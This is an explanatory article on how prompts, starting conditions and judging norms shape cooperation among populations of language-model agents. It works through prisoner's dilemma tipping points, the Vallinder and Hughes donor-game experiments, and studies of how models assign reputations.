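# How starting conditions, system prompts and norms shape cooperation in populations of AI agents

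## Social dilemmas, agent populations and why the starting point can matter

An agent population is a group of AI agents that interact repeatedly. Today the agents are usually language models with written instructions and some memory. Researchers study whether agents that each look after themselves end up helping or harming the group, a question economists and biologists have long asked about people and animals. Cooperation means giving up some private gain to help the group, and defection means keeping that gain. Two populations can play the same game for the same rewards and still settle into opposite habits because they started differently. The starting condition is everything set before the first interaction: the prompts, the first strategies, the agents' beliefs and memory, the mix of agents and the resources they share.

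*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can send as many requests as possible for its own user, or hold back to keep the service available. If too many send aggressively, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate. They act too quickly for users to approve each decision, but users still control the high-level instruction given at the start.

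### Agents, system prompts and memory

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads the situation, acts, reads the result and acts again. Game theorists use the word "agent" more loosely. Willis and colleagues apply it to anything that selects actions according to a strategy, including a short fixed program that a language model wrote beforehand. Research on agent populations includes both kinds.

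A model receives a body of text, called its context, before each output. The system prompt is the part of the context that sets out the agent's situation, role and goals before it acts, and it stays in place for the whole conversation. Instructions in the system prompt carry marginally more weight than the same words in a user's message, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *modifying system prompts*. The user's message may also be a small share of what the model reads. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists the system prompt, project files and memory among the other parts of the context.

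A language model does not ordinarily carry anything over from one call to the next, so any record of the past has to be added to its context. In working products, the agent often writes notes to a file and reads them later. In experiments, the researchers usually paste in a record of recent rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) set memory by the number of past rounds that the agents can see, from none to 80. The simulation in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) places agents on a network, gives each one a summary of its neighbours' last choices and payoffs, and asks it to reply "cooperate" or "defect". Apart from the tendencies it learned in training, the agent can therefore rely only on the text in its context, and at the start of the game the designer has written all of that text.

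### Social dilemmas and coordination games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without knowing the other's choice, and receive these points (the row player's first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
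| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting earns more either way, so two players who reason like this get 1 point each when they could have had 3. These numbers are a convention. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general form as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the payoff of a cooperator whose partner defects.

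The same conflict appears in larger groups. Suppose six players each have one unit they can contribute to a common pot, which is doubled and split equally among all six. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 2 units, compared with 1 if nobody does. But a contributed unit returns only a third of a unit to the player who gave it, so each player does better by keeping it, whatever the other five do.

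A coordination game, by contrast, has more than one stable outcome, meaning an outcome where nobody gains by switching alone. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and which side a country uses depends on its history. Conventions, such as a shared name for an object, work the same way. In some coordination games, one stable outcome is better for everybody. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 to each, or a hare alone, worth 3, while hunting the stag alone yields nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable, but a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt stag will sensibly go for the hare.

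How much the starting point can matter depends on the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the mix of players, so if the more successful behaviour spreads, every mixed population moves towards universal defection. In a coordination game, the better choice depends on what the others are doing, so early differences between populations can last.

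Repeating the prisoner's dilemma moves it from one category towards the other. In a repeated game, the same players meet for many rounds and can respond to what happened earlier, so a player who defects now can lose the partner's cooperation later. A strategy is then a rule that, in the words of *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, "specifies which action to play given the history of play".

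### A worked example: mirroring against always defecting

One example is a large population with two types of agent. Mirroring agents play tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. The others always defect. Agents meet in random pairs and play ten rounds with the payoffs above.

Over ten rounds, two mirroring agents always cooperate and earn 3 points a round, or 30 each. A mirroring agent paired with a defector earns 0 in the first round, then defects and earns 1 point in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. The defector earns 5 in the first round and 9 over the rest, for a total of 14. Two defectors earn 1 point a round, or 10 each.

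| Agent's type and partner | Total over 10 rounds | Total over 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring, with a mirroring partner | 30 | 9 |
| Mirroring, with a defector | 9 | 2 |
| Defector, with a mirroring partner | 14 | 7 |
| Defector, with a defector | 10 | 3 |

The ten-round totals have the structure of a coordination game, because an agent scores higher by matching its partner's strategy. Mirroring scores 30 against a mirroring agent, where defecting scores 14, and defecting scores 10 against a defector, where mirroring scores 9. An agent's average total therefore depends on how common each type is. If x is the share of mirroring agents, a mirroring agent can expect 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x, and a defector can expect 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x. These are equal when x = 1/17, about 6%, and mirroring scores higher above that share.

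In the three-round game, the average payoffs are 2 + 7x for mirroring and 3 + 4x for defecting, which are equal at x = 1/3. Mirroring agents have fewer rounds to recover the loss from the first encounter with a defector, so they need to meet each other more often to come out ahead.

To turn earnings into change over time, the example needs a rule for how behaviour spreads. Payoff-based imitation is a rule by which agents, or the users who set them up, copy those who earned more. The simplest version for a large population multiplies each type's share, every generation, by its earnings relative to the population average. Start both games with 20% mirroring agents:

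| Generation | Mirroring share, 10-round game | Mirroring share, 3-round game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 34% | 14% |
| 6 | 65% | 9% |
| 9 | 93% | 4% |

One population is heading for universal cooperation and 30 points a match, and the other for universal defection and 3 points a match. They differ only in the number of rounds they play, which puts the same 20% starting share on opposite sides of the dividing line. Within either game, moving the starting share across that line would also switch the outcome.

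That line is the tipping point, the share of agents (or in other settings the level of generosity) at which the long-run outcome switches. A long-run state's basin of attraction is the set of starting conditions that lead to it. In the ten-round game, the basin of cooperation covers starting shares of mirroring agents from 1/17 to 1, about 94% of the possible range. In the three-round game, it covers two thirds of the range. A population can look very different from the state it is moving towards. In the ten-round game, cooperation will win even if only 10% of agents start out mirroring and the other 90% defect.

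This calculation comes from *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004). The tipping point is (d − b) / (a − b − c + d), where a is what mirroring agents earn with each other, b is what a mirroring agent earns with a defector, c is what that defector earns, and d is what defectors earn with each other. With the payoffs used here and n rounds, this simplifies to 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/7 for five rounds and roughly 0.5% for a hundred. For two rounds it is 1, so mirroring agents never do better than defectors from any mixed start.

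The example leaves out several things that matter in real populations, including any third strategy. If everyone knows that round ten is the last, an agent can mirror for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns it 32 points instead of 30 against a mirroring partner. Researchers often avoid this by making the length uncertain. If the game has a 90% chance of continuing after every round, it lasts ten rounds on average and the average totals stay the same, but no agent can plan for the final round.

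More strategies also make the basins harder to describe, since a single number no longer captures the starting mix. *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat* (2017) maps them by varying the initial fractions of the strategies in steps of one tenth and following each mix to its end state. For some costs of cooperation, the same system reaches different end states from different mixes. There may also be no exact formula for the boundary between basins. For a version of the repeated game with restarts, *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) derives a dividing line that gives only an upper bound on the size of the basin of defection.

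The table of generations also leaves out chance. Its effects average out in a large population, but they can push a population of a dozen agents across a tipping point in either direction. Nowak and colleagues calculated what happens when one mirroring agent enters a small population of defectors. An agent with no advantage would take over with probability 1/N, where N is the population size. With these payoffs, and if earnings have only a weak influence on who spreads, a lone mirroring agent in a population of four has a better chance than that once the game lasts seven rounds or more, though it still fails most of the time. So the tipping point in a small population is better read as the point where the odds start to favor the other strategy than as a barrier that chance can't cross.

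### Four kinds of starting text

With language-model agents, a designer rarely sets the share of mirroring agents directly. Instead, the designer writes text that affects which strategies appear. The text can do this in at least four ways, which differ in how much the model must infer.

Explicit instructions state how a model should behave. Willis and colleagues have a language model design a strategy under a prompt that contains the line "Be" followed by an attitude, such as "selfish". The attitude settles which side of the dilemma to take, but the model must still decide how a selfish agent would play twenty rounds with the same opponents. A selfish agent that expects its opponents to copy its moves has good reason to cooperate in most of those rounds.

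An implied goal, such as "maximise long-run profit", specifies what the agent should achieve but not how. Liu and colleagues require their agents to aim for cumulative reward over the long term, to discourage short-sighted defection. Whether such a goal favours cooperation depends on the other players. In the ten-round example, an agent maximising its own total should mirror if it believes more than one partner in 17 mirrors, and defect otherwise.

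A hint about consequences gives the agent a fact and leaves it to draw the conclusion. One hint that is true in the example is "If everyone defects, each of you will earn 10 points instead of 30." This gives an agent a reason to try cooperation if it wants a high total, but not if it wants to outscore its partner. In the example, an agent that always defects never earns less than its partner, while one that mirrors its partner never earns more. Such hints can be hard to separate from the plain rules of the game. Liu and colleagues, for instance, include in their prompts the statement that play will continue with 99% probability, which is a rule but also draws attention to the future.

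A norm is a shared expectation about how agents should act, whether written down, voted on or only followed. A starting norm might be "Members of this group cooperate with anyone who cooperated last time." Unlike an instruction about one agent's conduct, a norm applies to everyone, so an agent that knows the others have read it can revise its guess about what they will do. Even a self-interested agent may then expect to do better by mirroring what others did last time. Designers can also rule norms out, as Willis and colleagues do with a prompt that describes the opponents as independent strategies from other AI systems, with "no shared norms or predetermined coordination".

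Real prompts tend to mix these kinds. Suppose a researcher replaces a prompt that has a selfish instruction and no norm with one that has a group goal and a written norm, and cooperation rises. The researcher cannot tell from this comparison which change caused the increase.

### How starting text acts over time

An effect on the opening round may not last, but a weak effect can grow. Text written before the game can in three ways influence what happens long afterwards.

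A sentence in a system prompt that affects only an agent's first move can still determine the course of a whole match, even after that move has dropped out of the agents' memory. Suppose two agents each copy the other's previous move for ten rounds. If both open with cooperation, they keep cooperating and earn 30 points each. If both open with defection, they keep defecting and earn 10 each. If one opens with cooperation and the other with defection, they take turns exploiting each other and earn 25 each.

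The starting point can change the rule an agent uses to respond to others. Imagine four players, one of whom always defects. The other three begin by cooperating. If each continues as long as at least one opponent cooperated in the previous round, the three cooperate indefinitely. If each continues only when all three opponents cooperated, they all stop in round two. The first round is identical in both cases, so opening moves alone would not reveal the difference. An agent that cannot see past rounds cannot use such a rule, and each round becomes a separate one-round dilemma. The prompt used by Willis and colleagues requires the model to specify both what to do in the first round and when to cooperate or defect.

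The starting point can also change what later agents inherit or copy. Some experiments replace agents generation by generation and show newcomers the strategies of successful predecessors. In others, users compare results and adopt a better earner's setup. In Willis and colleagues' model of this second process, each user looks at one random peer and copies that peer's choice of model and attitude with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). The gap is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly earnings count. At β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a peer with the greatest possible lead about 73% of the time. Users copy the instruction that produced a strategy, not the strategy itself. Copying can also depend on something other than earnings. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others, so early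 behaviour affects later behaviour through reputation.

The three routes affect one another. If a prompt makes first moves slightly more generous, agents that reciprocate may earn more early on. More users would then copy those agents' instructions, which would change the mix of agents that the next generation meets. This can decide the outcome when the population is near a tipping point, but the same prompt may have no lasting effect when the population is deep inside a basin of attraction.

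### Why a difference between prompts needs several runs

A run is one complete repetition of an experiment. Language models sample their outputs at random, so two runs with identical prompts will differ somewhere, and the dynamics described above can magnify a small early difference into opposite endings. Suppose a population is equally likely to end in cooperation or defection under each of two prompts. With one run per prompt, the endings will differ half the time even though the choice of prompt has no effect. With three runs per prompt, about one in 32 experiments will, by chance, have all cooperation under one prompt and all defection under the other.

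Adding agents or rounds does not solve this, because all the decisions in a run share one history. A run of a thousand rounds among twelve agents is still a single observation of where such populations end up.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. When outcomes are split almost evenly, differences of up to about 14 percentage points are within the usual margin of error with 100 runs per condition. With 500 runs, the margin is about 6 points. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended an earlier study of strategies written by language models and used 500 runs per condition, judging 100 too few for one of the questions. Even so, a gap of about 7 points between the new and earlier results could have been sampling error.

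The earlier study *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) began some simulations with four agents each of an aggressive, a cooperative and a neutral type, and others with eight aggressive agents and two of each other type. At each step, the simulation cloned one agent, chosen with a probability proportional to its earnings, and removed another at random, until one type was left. If all types earned the same, each type's chance of winning would equal its starting share. Aggressive agents that started with eight of the twelve places would then take over in two thirds of the runs by chance, so only a departure from that baseline is evidence that the prompt gave them an advantage or a handicap.

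## The donor game: first-generation generosity and what later agents inherit

We can calculate the tipping point for the mirroring agents in the worked example. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, suggested that populations of language models have tipping points too, though nobody can yet calculate them in advance. They started five populations from the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same prompts. Over ten generations, three became much more cooperative and two did not. Those three had been slightly more generous from the start. Five populations is a small sample, and the rise in cooperation has another possible explanation that doesn't involve a tipping point.

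### Helping strangers for the sake of a reputation

In the donor game, agents meet in pairs, and one agent, the donor, can give up an amount c so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. The donor will face someone else next time, so the recipient can't return the favour. A self-interested donor should therefore keep everything unless indirect reciprocity makes giving worthwhile, which requires agents to have some kind of reputation.

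The simplest kind is the image score. In *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, each act of helping adds a point to an agent's score, each refusal takes a point away, and others help only agents with a positive score. Suppose everyone else follows this rule and one refusal is enough to lose the next gift. Refusing saves the donor c today, but with probability q the next donor knows about the refusal and withholds b, so the donor loses qb on average. Giving is the better choice when qb > c. If the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up, more than half of donors have to know the recipient's score for giving to be the better choice.

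People behave somewhat like this. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had eight groups of ten Swiss students play under pseudonyms. Helping cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4, and players could see every earlier choice. Vallinder and Hughes cite this experiment, among others, for the finding that people more readily help those who have helped others.

A known weakness of image scoring is that an agent loses a point for refusing to help a notorious free-rider, just as it would for refusing an agent that helps others. Mistakes make this worse. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that cooperation under image scoring stops being stable once agents sometimes fail to make a gift they intended. More complex rules for judging reputations can fix the problem.

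### Twelve agents and ten generations

In Vallinder and Hughes's version, twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, the donor gives up as much as it likes and the recipient gets twice that amount. Roles alternate. The game lasts twelve rounds, but the agents do not know how many there will be, so they cannot plan to defect at the end. According to the system prompt, the goal is to have as many units as possible after the final round, and the best-performing half will survive. These two aims can conflict. A gift lowers the donor's own total and raises that of a competitor for one of the six surviving places.

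Before play begins, each agent thinks step by step and then writes its strategy in a single sentence, which reappears in its prompt every time it donates. The donor also sees how much the recipient owns and a trace of up to three earlier gifts. The trace starts with the share of its holdings that the recipient gave last time and who received it, then shows the share that this earlier partner had given in the round before, and so on. From the second round onwards every donor knows the recipient's last gift, so q is 1. With b at twice c, the condition for image scoring holds easily, but theorists derived it for yes-or-no gifts, so it is only a rough guide here.

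Vallinder and Hughes arranged the pairings to keep agents from meeting again, which would make direct repayment impossible. Some repeat meetings are unavoidable, however, because each agent plays twelve rounds and alternating roles leave it only six possible partners. Even so, an agent that wanted to repay a particular partner would have little information to act on, because its prompt as donor doesn't list its own past dealings.

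After the game, the six richest agents survive and keep their strategies. Six new agents read those strategies and the scores they earned, with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." All twelve agents then play again with fresh resources. Vallinder and Hughes think of the break between generations as the moment when users drop assistants that did badly, or when developers give them new prompts. They ran the procedure five times for each of three models, using only one model in each run.

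### What generosity is worth

The measure of cooperation is the average number of units an agent holds at the end. If every donor always gives everything, six agents each give up 10 units in the first round and the other six each gain 20. Half the population then has 30 units and half has none, for an average of 15. The agents who hold all the units donate next, so each further round doubles the average. It reaches 30 after round two, 60 after round three, and 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720 after round twelve.

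At that point half of the agents own 61,440 units and the rest own nothing, purely because of who received last. To keep this from deciding who survives, Vallinder and Hughes have the agents play the game twice in each generation, so that each agent is a recipient in the final round of one game, and rank them by their average over both.

The same arithmetic gives the outcome when every donor gives a fixed share of its holdings:

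| Share given in every round | Average holdings after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Final resources therefore stretch the differences between populations. Going from half to three quarters multiplies the result by almost nine.

### Fifteen populations from 2024

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all now several generations old. Claude's populations did best. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who interviewed both researchers for the episode *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, put their final averages at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units, which corresponds in the table above to giving about three quarters of one's holdings each round. Gemini reached a few hundred. GPT-4o's results fit on an axis that ends at 40 in the conference version, which Vallinder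 and Hughes (2025) published under the same title.

The averages hide differences between populations of the same model. All five GPT-4o populations started with low generosity and became less generous over the generations. In several Gemini populations, generosity rose for some generations and then collapsed. It never rose much in two of Claude's five populations, which fits poorly with Vallinder and Hughes's description of cooperation in Claude's populations as reliable. In each model's best run, the average share given rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

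Vallinder and Hughes then added a sentence to the prompt that let a donor punish a recipient by spending x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's. Gemini's agents did this in about 14% of encounters and impoverished themselves. GPT-4o's agents changed little. More of Claude's populations improved than before, but its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. That is about four punishments in 7,200 encounters (five runs of ten generations, with two games of 72 encounters in each generation). So few punishments can hardly explain the improvement in several populations, which may have come from the threat of punishment, the mere mention of it in the prompt, or luck.

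Other variations did not change the ranking. Claude's populations still improved, and GPT-4o's still declined, when recipients got 1.5 or 3 times the gift instead of twice. Cutting the trace from three gifts to one weakened the growth of cooperation in Claude and eliminated it in Gemini. Hughes reported in the interview that, in preliminary tests, Claude's agents seemed to treat fair refusals (of a free-rider) and unfair ones alike, which suggests that they did not use the longer trace to tell the two apart. It may instead have given them a better idea of how much the agents around them were giving.

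### What the strategies turned into

Agents inherit strategies as written sentences, so anyone can read what evolved. One first-generation Claude agent started by giving 40% and afterwards gave the average of the three gifts in the trace, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. A tenth-generation agent started by giving 62%. After that, it took a weighted average of the gifts in the trace, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own last gift, then added 19% and capped the result at 89%.

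The added 19% matters more than the weights. If everyone follows this rule, and the 19% means percentage points, gifts go from 62% to 81% and reach the ceiling by round three. The rule also discourages giving nothing to some extent, because a recipient who gave nothing last time gets 25% of the donor's holdings instead of 89%. For example, when an agent has 100 units and everyone in the population gives 89%, next round's donors will each hold about 184 units. If the agent gives 89, it keeps 11 and then receives 328, for a total of 339. If it gives nothing, it keeps 100 and receives 92, for a total of 192.

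Some of the added detail had no effect. The same strategy raises donations "in the final 14% of rounds", but an agent that doesn't know the length of the game can't identify those rounds. Another Claude strategy contains an adjustment that starts after round 15, although the game has only twelve rounds.

GPT-4o's strategies also became more elaborate, but they grew less generous rather than more. One first-generation agent opened by donating 20%, while tenth-generation agents opened with 6% or, in one case, planned to "Start with a 1% donation to maximize initial resource conservation". With opening donations this low, two such agents who meet after the first round have no evidence that anyone is worth trusting.

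### Is there a tipping point near one half?

Vallinder and Hughes proposed that a population starting below some level of generosity is "doomed to mutual defection". In the two Claude runs that failed, first-generation donors gave an average of 44% and 47% of their holdings. In the three that succeeded, they gave 50%, 53% and 54%. If there is a tipping point, it should lie between 47% and 50%.

The clean split among the five runs could be due to chance. If starting generosity had nothing to do with the outcome, the two runs that failed would still be the two that started least generous one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two runs from five.

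More runs would deal with luck, but they would not change the fact that Vallinder and Hughes observed the starting generosity rather than setting it. The figures are averages over the whole first generation, so they already include twelve rounds of agents responding to one another. If the first agents in one run happened to write strategies that match a generous partner and then add a little, they would give more in the first generation, and their successors would give more in the fifth because they inherited that kind of rule. Setting every opening gift to 54% in a population with worse rules might have no effect on later giving. Wealth can't explain the persistence because each generation starts again from 10 units, so whatever carries over has to be in the strategies.

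Gemini's results are hard to explain with a single tipping point in initial generosity. When Vallinder and Hughes compared the best run of each model, Claude's initial gifts were not much larger than Gemini's, yet Gemini's populations achieved little cooperation. If there is a tipping point, it presumably differs between models, so initial generosity only partly determines the outcome.

In the interview, Vallinder also described some unsystematic attempts to change the starting level of cooperation through the prompt. Telling the models to cooperate worked. Hinting that others would cooperate with those who cooperated did surprisingly little for GPT-4o. Giving all agents the same personality profile, with scores on five traits chosen to favour cooperation, raised GPT-4o's cooperation a great deal. But Vallinder never saw GPT-4o's cooperation grow from one generation to the next with any of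 these prompts. For the explicit instruction, this proves little, since agents that already give everything have no room to improve. The personality result is harder to reconcile with the tipping-point idea, because cooperation started higher and still didn't grow, but without the numbers it is hard to say how much it counts against the idea.

The initial mix of models may also matter. Vallinder tested a mixed population with four agents from each model and two newcomers from each per generation. It finished only slightly above GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time. Vallinder guessed that GPT-4o's agents first exploited the generous agents, who then adapted.

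To test the tipping point properly, researchers could fix the first generation's opening gifts at, say, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, leave the rest of the agents' strategies unchanged, and count how many populations succeed at each level. A Claude run cost $10.21 in 2024, so 25 runs at each level would have cost about $1,000. Vallinder and Hughes published ten more Claude runs with the original settings, but they reported only the resources over time, not the starting gifts needed to test the pattern.

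### Selection, or a habit of rewriting

Strategies in the experiment can change at two points, when poor agents disappear and when newcomers rewrite what the survivors pass on. The most obvious explanation for Claude's success is that generous agents earned more, survived and spread their rules. The population would also become more generous if Claude tended to make any strategy a bit kinder when asked to modify it.

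Such a habit could change giving substantially even if survival were completely random and generosity brought no advantage. Suppose each newcomer gives 5 percentage points more than the survivors it learned from. Half the population is new in each generation, so the average rises by 2.5 points each time. A population that began at 50% would give 72.5% after nine rounds of replacement. If newcomers gave 5 points less instead, the result would be a decline like GPT-4o's. Vallinder and Hughes call this mutation bias. Others call it drift, although biologists usually reserve that word for random change, and this change tends in one direction.

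A free-rider does badly in a population that became cooperative through selection, because the prevailing strategies reward givers. Drift doesn't guarantee such strategies, so a single selfish agent might do very well if cooperation arose that way.

Vallinder and Hughes raised the possibility themselves and found signs of both processes. In Claude's best run, newcomers were frequently more generous than survivors, and in GPT-4o's they were less generous, as drift would predict. To test for selection, they compared the agents that survived each generation with those that did not. Survivors had been more generous in six of ten generations in Claude's best run and in only two of ten in GPT-4o's. They called the effect "quite weak", and Claude's six is very little evidence of selection, since a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time. GPT-4o's two is stronger evidence,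 since a coin gives two heads or fewer only about 5% of the time, and it suggests that selection favoured less generous agents. However, each result comes from a single run, the best of five for that model.

### A market with selection switched off

People who evolve computer programs can separate the effects of selection and rewriting by removing selection and seeing what rewriting does alone. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does this for programs that a language model rewrites. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to populations of agents, and cited the gap in Vallinder and Hughes's design as one of their reasons.

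Their agents are twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer Anthropic model. In each of 25 rounds, every agent gets the same arithmetic problem, such as finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. The agents differ only in their system prompts, which all descend from one plain two-sentence prompt. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the other, mistakes are free but every token of output (a short piece of text) costs 1 unit. Agents whose balance drops below zero are removed. To replace them, the model rewrites the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. It is told to vary the prompt, but the instruction mentions neither the market nor any goal.

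Agents started out losing units in both markets. They answered 37% of problems correctly, which loses about 215 units a round in the first market, and used around 309 tokens, which loses 209 in the second. They never learned the payment rule or their own results, so they could not plan around the rule.

The third condition has no money. Two agents chosen at random leave in every round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts take their places. Any lasting trend in this neutral condition has to come from the rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

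| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection may not account for all of the 57-percentage-point gain in the first row, because accuracy also rose by 29 points, about half as much, in the neutral condition, which had no selection. With ten runs, Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause of that smaller rise (p = 0.12 after correcting for the number of tests). The 29 points may also overstate how much drift contributed to the gain in the accuracy market. The neutral condition replaced two agents a round, while the market replaced only 0.74 on average, so prompts were rewritten more often without selection.

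Comparing each market with the neutral condition is more careful than comparing it with its own first round. Final accuracy was higher than neutral in the first market and lower in the second, where token use was also lower. All three differences were statistically significant. The rise in token use in the first market could not be distinguished from the effect of rewriting alone. Prompts tended to become more elaborate without selection, but selection in the second market easily overcame this drift. Late prompts there included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the second market's ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

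These results show that both processes can be large in a population of language models and that a control can separate them, though they don't measure cooperation. Researchers could easily add the same control to the donor game by choosing the six survivors at random. They would also have to remove or shuffle the scores that newcomers see, because a newcomer that copies the highest scorer is also selecting. Until someone does this, Claude's rising curves are good evidence that cooperation can grow over generations, but they only weakly support any explanation of why.

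### Newer models

No one appears to have published a direct repeat of the ten-generation design with models from 2025 or 2026. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test. It had eight models play a donation game without inheritance, with five runs each. Every agent's goal was to maximise its own long-term gain. In the basic version, donors knew nothing about a recipient's past conduct towards others, which amounts to setting q to zero. Six of the eight models never gave, while GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%.

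Zhu and colleagues then let each recipient broadcast a message about how the donor had behaved. Giving rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. So most of these models could sustain indirect reciprocity from the first generation if they could share reputations, without ten generations of inherited advice. But the outcome was not certain from the start. Qwen3-235B-Instruct cooperated 69% of the time, with a standard error of 24 points, about the largest possible with five runs. Some of its populations must have given nearly always and others hardly ever, even though Zhu and colleagues had set sampling randomness to its minimum.

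They also criticise Vallinder and Hughes for using a game of finite length, in which self-interested agents should defect throughout. The proof of this assumes that the agents know when the game will end. Vallinder and Hughes did not tell them, which weakens the objection.

The ranking of the three companies' models has probably changed. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models. That study used a prisoner's dilemma and a different method of selection, so it doesn't overturn the 2024 result for GPT-4o, but it is a reason to doubt that the result reflects a lasting trait of OpenAI's models.

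## Telling agents how to judge one another

The agents in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game could see what others had given, but nobody told them how to judge it. A designer can also give agents a rule for judging one another. An agent that refuses to help a known free-rider might deserve blame, or credit for not rewarding someone who never gives. In theory, the choice between these judgments can greatly affect how much a population cooperates.

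### Four judging rules

A judging rule sets the donor's new standing based on whether the donor helped and whether the recipient was in good or bad standing. There are four possible cases, so the whole rule fits in one column of a table.

| Case | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a recipient in good standing | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a recipient in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
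| Helped a recipient in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a recipient in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Suppose Ana has refused to help someone in good standing, which puts her in bad standing under all four rules. Ben then refuses to help Ana. The next donor, Carla, helps only people in good standing. Under simple standing and stern judging, Ben keeps his good standing and Carla helps him. Under image scoring, he loses it, so Carla refuses him and loses her own good standing. The next donor who follows Carla's strategy then refuses her and loses good standing too.

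If Ben helps Ana instead, he stays in good standing under image scoring and simple standing. People who help everybody therefore keep their good standing, and free-riders can exploit them. Stern judging prevents this by putting Ben in bad standing. Under shunning, Ben loses his good standing whatever he does, so merely meeting Ana harms him.

### Which rule do language models apply?

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) measured the rules that 21 language models use to judge others when they aren't given one. Each prompt told the model whether it had previously thought a recipient was good or bad and whether a donor had helped that recipient, then asked for a one-word opinion of the donor, "good" or "bad". Combining these four cases with five phrasings and different names and requests for help produced 43,200 prompts, or 10,800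 per case. A model's rule is the share of "good" answers it gives in each case, so a verdict can be a probability instead of a fixed label.

| Model | Helped good | Refused good | Helped bad | Refused bad | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 3% | 100% | 53% | Between image scoring and simple standing |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing, loosely |
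| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |

Almost all the models approved of helping a recipient in good standing and mostly disapproved of refusing one, but they disagreed about recipients in bad standing. Within most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the 21 models close to stern judging.

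The verdicts behind these averages varied considerably with the wording of the prompt. When it spelled out a concrete need and what the donor would give up by helping, models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing to help someone in bad standing than when the prompt was vague. Changing the names in the story shifted some verdicts by up to about 10%. Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also often declined to give a verdict, mostly when the donor had not helped, so their figures for refusals cover only the cases they judged.

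### From a verdict to long-run cooperation

Pires and colleagues then asked what would happen to a population that adopted each model's verdicts, as people might if they consulted a chatbot about one another. The population is mathematical, with no people or language models playing the game. Each of its 100 players always helps, never helps, or helps only those in good standing. Helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 5. Players tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally switch strategy at random. They also fail to help when they meant to, or misremember someone's standing, each 1% of the time.

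Because of the random switches, the population can reach any mix of strategies from any other, so the starting mix has no effect on the long-run average. The judging rule has a large effect. When everyone shares the same opinion of each player, donors help in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the language models' rules lie between image scoring and simple standing, so donors would help in roughly 50% to 75% of encounters under them.

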